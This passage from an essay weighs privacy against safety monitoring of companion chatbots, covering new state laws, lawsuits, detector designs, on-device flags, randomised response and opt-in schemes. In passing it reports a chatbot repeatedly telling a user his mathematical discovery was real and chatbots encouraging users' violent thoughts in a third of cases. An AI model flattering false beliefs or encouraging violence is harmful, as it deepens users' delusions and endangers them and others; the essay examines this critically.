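Newer laws require some detection. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, the California law also requires operators to report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying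 anyone.

These duties conflict with data minimisation less than they might seem to, because neither law requires operators to look for false beliefs. A user can express suicidal thoughts in a single message, so a company can detect the message, show a crisis line and keep only a count. A duty to detect a belief that grew over three weeks would require the company to keep some record of those weeks.

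In a December 2025 letter quoted by Moore and colleagues, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers introduce safeguards to reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A company could respond by testing its models and screening replies, without assessing any user. But the attorneys general also wanted companies to notify users who had been exposed to such outputs, so companies would have to record which accounts received them. The letter is not a law, though its signatories can sue under existing consumer-protection statutes.

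Lawsuits add to the pressure. The Tumbler Ridge survivors and the British Columbia government accuse OpenAI of negligence. OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker's account, which shows that it knew something was wrong. Each new monitor gives a company more such knowledge. Fear of liability may lead some companies to report users too readily and others to avoid monitoring.

Deleting data can also protect the company and harm the user. If OpenAI had erased Brooks's conversation and he had kept no copy, he would have had little evidence of what ChatGPT told him. Letting users download their transcripts before the company deletes its copy protects their privacy and helps them hold the company accountable.

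### Can a monitor work with less?

Akpinar and colleagues propose labelling only the chatbot's replies. They would also encrypt the results, restrict access to them and delete them once they are no longer needed. To avoid having staff read users' chats, they would validate the detectors on artificial conversations and outside datasets. They acknowledge that the probabilities estimated by a detector validated this way may be wrong for real users.

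Reading only the chatbot's replies can still expose private information, because chatbots often restated what the user had written in the harmed users' logs. A reply such as "your sister doesn't understand your discovery" reveals both a family quarrel and the user's belief that they have made a discovery. Reading only replies also leaves out much of what a monitor needs, including how certain the user is, whether they have slept, and whether they explained at the start that they were writing a novel.

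Finally, Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge specific users or conversations. A company that followed this advice could still discover that its chatbot had become too flattering and retrain it, but it could not use the flags to decide that a particular user needed help. Retraining might help later users while the current user's beliefs grew more distorted.

Processing on the user's own device could fill part of that gap. The company could label each reply and send the flags to the user's phone, which would add them up and suggest a break when the total passed a threshold, so the company would not need to know the total. Any phone could run the first stage of Akpinar and colleagues' detector, which needs only about 25,000 weights to turn an embedding into eight scores, but a much larger model has to produce the embedding. Most chatbots also run on the company's servers,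 so the company would still receive the conversation, and only the inference about the user would stay private. Someone who switched phones or cleared the app would lose the record, and no human reviewer could step in.

A company can also measure a problem across all its users without learning anyone's answer. In a method called randomised response, each phone flips a virtual coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether the user's score has passed the threshold. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If *q* is the share of phones that report "yes", the estimated share of users above the threshold is

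*p* = 2 × (*q* − 0.25)

If the true share is 0.07 per cent, about 25.035 per cent of phones will report "yes". A "yes" from one phone raises the chance that its owner is above the threshold only from 0.07 to 0.21 per cent. With 900 million users, the typical error in the estimate would be about 0.003 percentage points, small enough for the company to detect a rise after a bad update. With one million users, it would be about 0.09 points, larger than the share the company is trying to measure. The method therefore suits the largest companies. Like any aggregate analysis, it cannot help an individual in a spiral.

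Opt-in monitoring is the easiest kind to justify legally and ethically, but it would miss many of the people it is meant to protect. Someone with bipolar disorder could ask for it while well, much as some patients write instructions for their care in a future crisis. Brooks, however, had no history of mental illness and would have had no reason to sign up. A scheme that appealed mainly to people with a diagnosis would also miss many of the people in the Human Line Project's reports, who had no known earlier mental illness.

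Letting users see, correct and delete the notes would catch some errors, and the GDPR already gives people rights of access and, in many cases, erasure. A note that read "may be delusional" could confirm a frightened user's suspicions. "Nobody outside this chat has checked the calculation" is less intrusive and more useful, though a user whose beliefs are becoming more distorted might still delete it. A company could reasonably accept that loss when the note concerned only a belief, but keep notes about an explicit threat to life for a short time even if the user asked to delete them. It would need to explain this exception before the user wrote anything, especially since OpenAI's limited safety context already stays on when a user turns off memory.

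Research needs more data than any of these designs would provide. Morrin proposes that patients donate their transcripts to researchers, who would store identities separately and work in secure systems. The harmed users' logs came from a similar but smaller arrangement, in which participants, or in some cases their families, chose to share them. Donated transcripts would let researchers test whether a monitor helps before a company applies it to everyone.

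### Care or surveillance?

Companies arguably owe vulnerable users some monitoring because their chatbots contribute to the harm. A library is not responsible for what its readers conclude, but ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that his discovery was real. Moore and colleagues found that when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. People in a spiral also struggle to protect themselves, because the harmful belief makes help seem unnecessary. A company that already uses past chats to personalise its replies has a weak case for calling those chats too private to use for safety.

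Privacy also has to be weighed against other people's safety. Huxiu compares the problem to the Tarasoff case, in which California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. But a therapist's patient has chosen therapy, whereas Brooks had only asked about pi. A therapist also has training, knows the patient and can lose a licence for breaking confidentiality.

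Opponents can answer that a threat justifies more intrusion than a belief does, and that being wrong about mathematics is legal. A system that records who holds implausible beliefs, and how firmly, could help a government find religious or political dissidents, and the company that built it might be unable to refuse. Its errors would most affect people whose faith, writing or way of speaking is unusual. The loss of privacy is also certain, whereas nobody has yet shown that monitored users fare better.

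A company can reduce much of the danger by changing how its chatbot behaves, without assessing the user. It should do this first, because its duty to stop reinforcing delusions does not by itself entitle it to look for signs of them in users' conversations. Harder cases would remain, such as users who are misled by true but one-sided answers or who arrive already convinced of something false.

For those users, the objection to monitoring depends largely on who sees the estimate and how long the company keeps it. If a temporary score that no person sees prompts the chatbot to ask whether anyone else has checked an idea, that intrudes about as much as an attentive listener would. The same estimate becomes much more like surveillance if the company keeps it for months and lets the staff who decide on police referrals consult it. A company could prevent this by keeping its enforcement records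 separate from notes written to help a user. OpenAI promises no such separation in either its description of its human review or its announcement of safety summaries.
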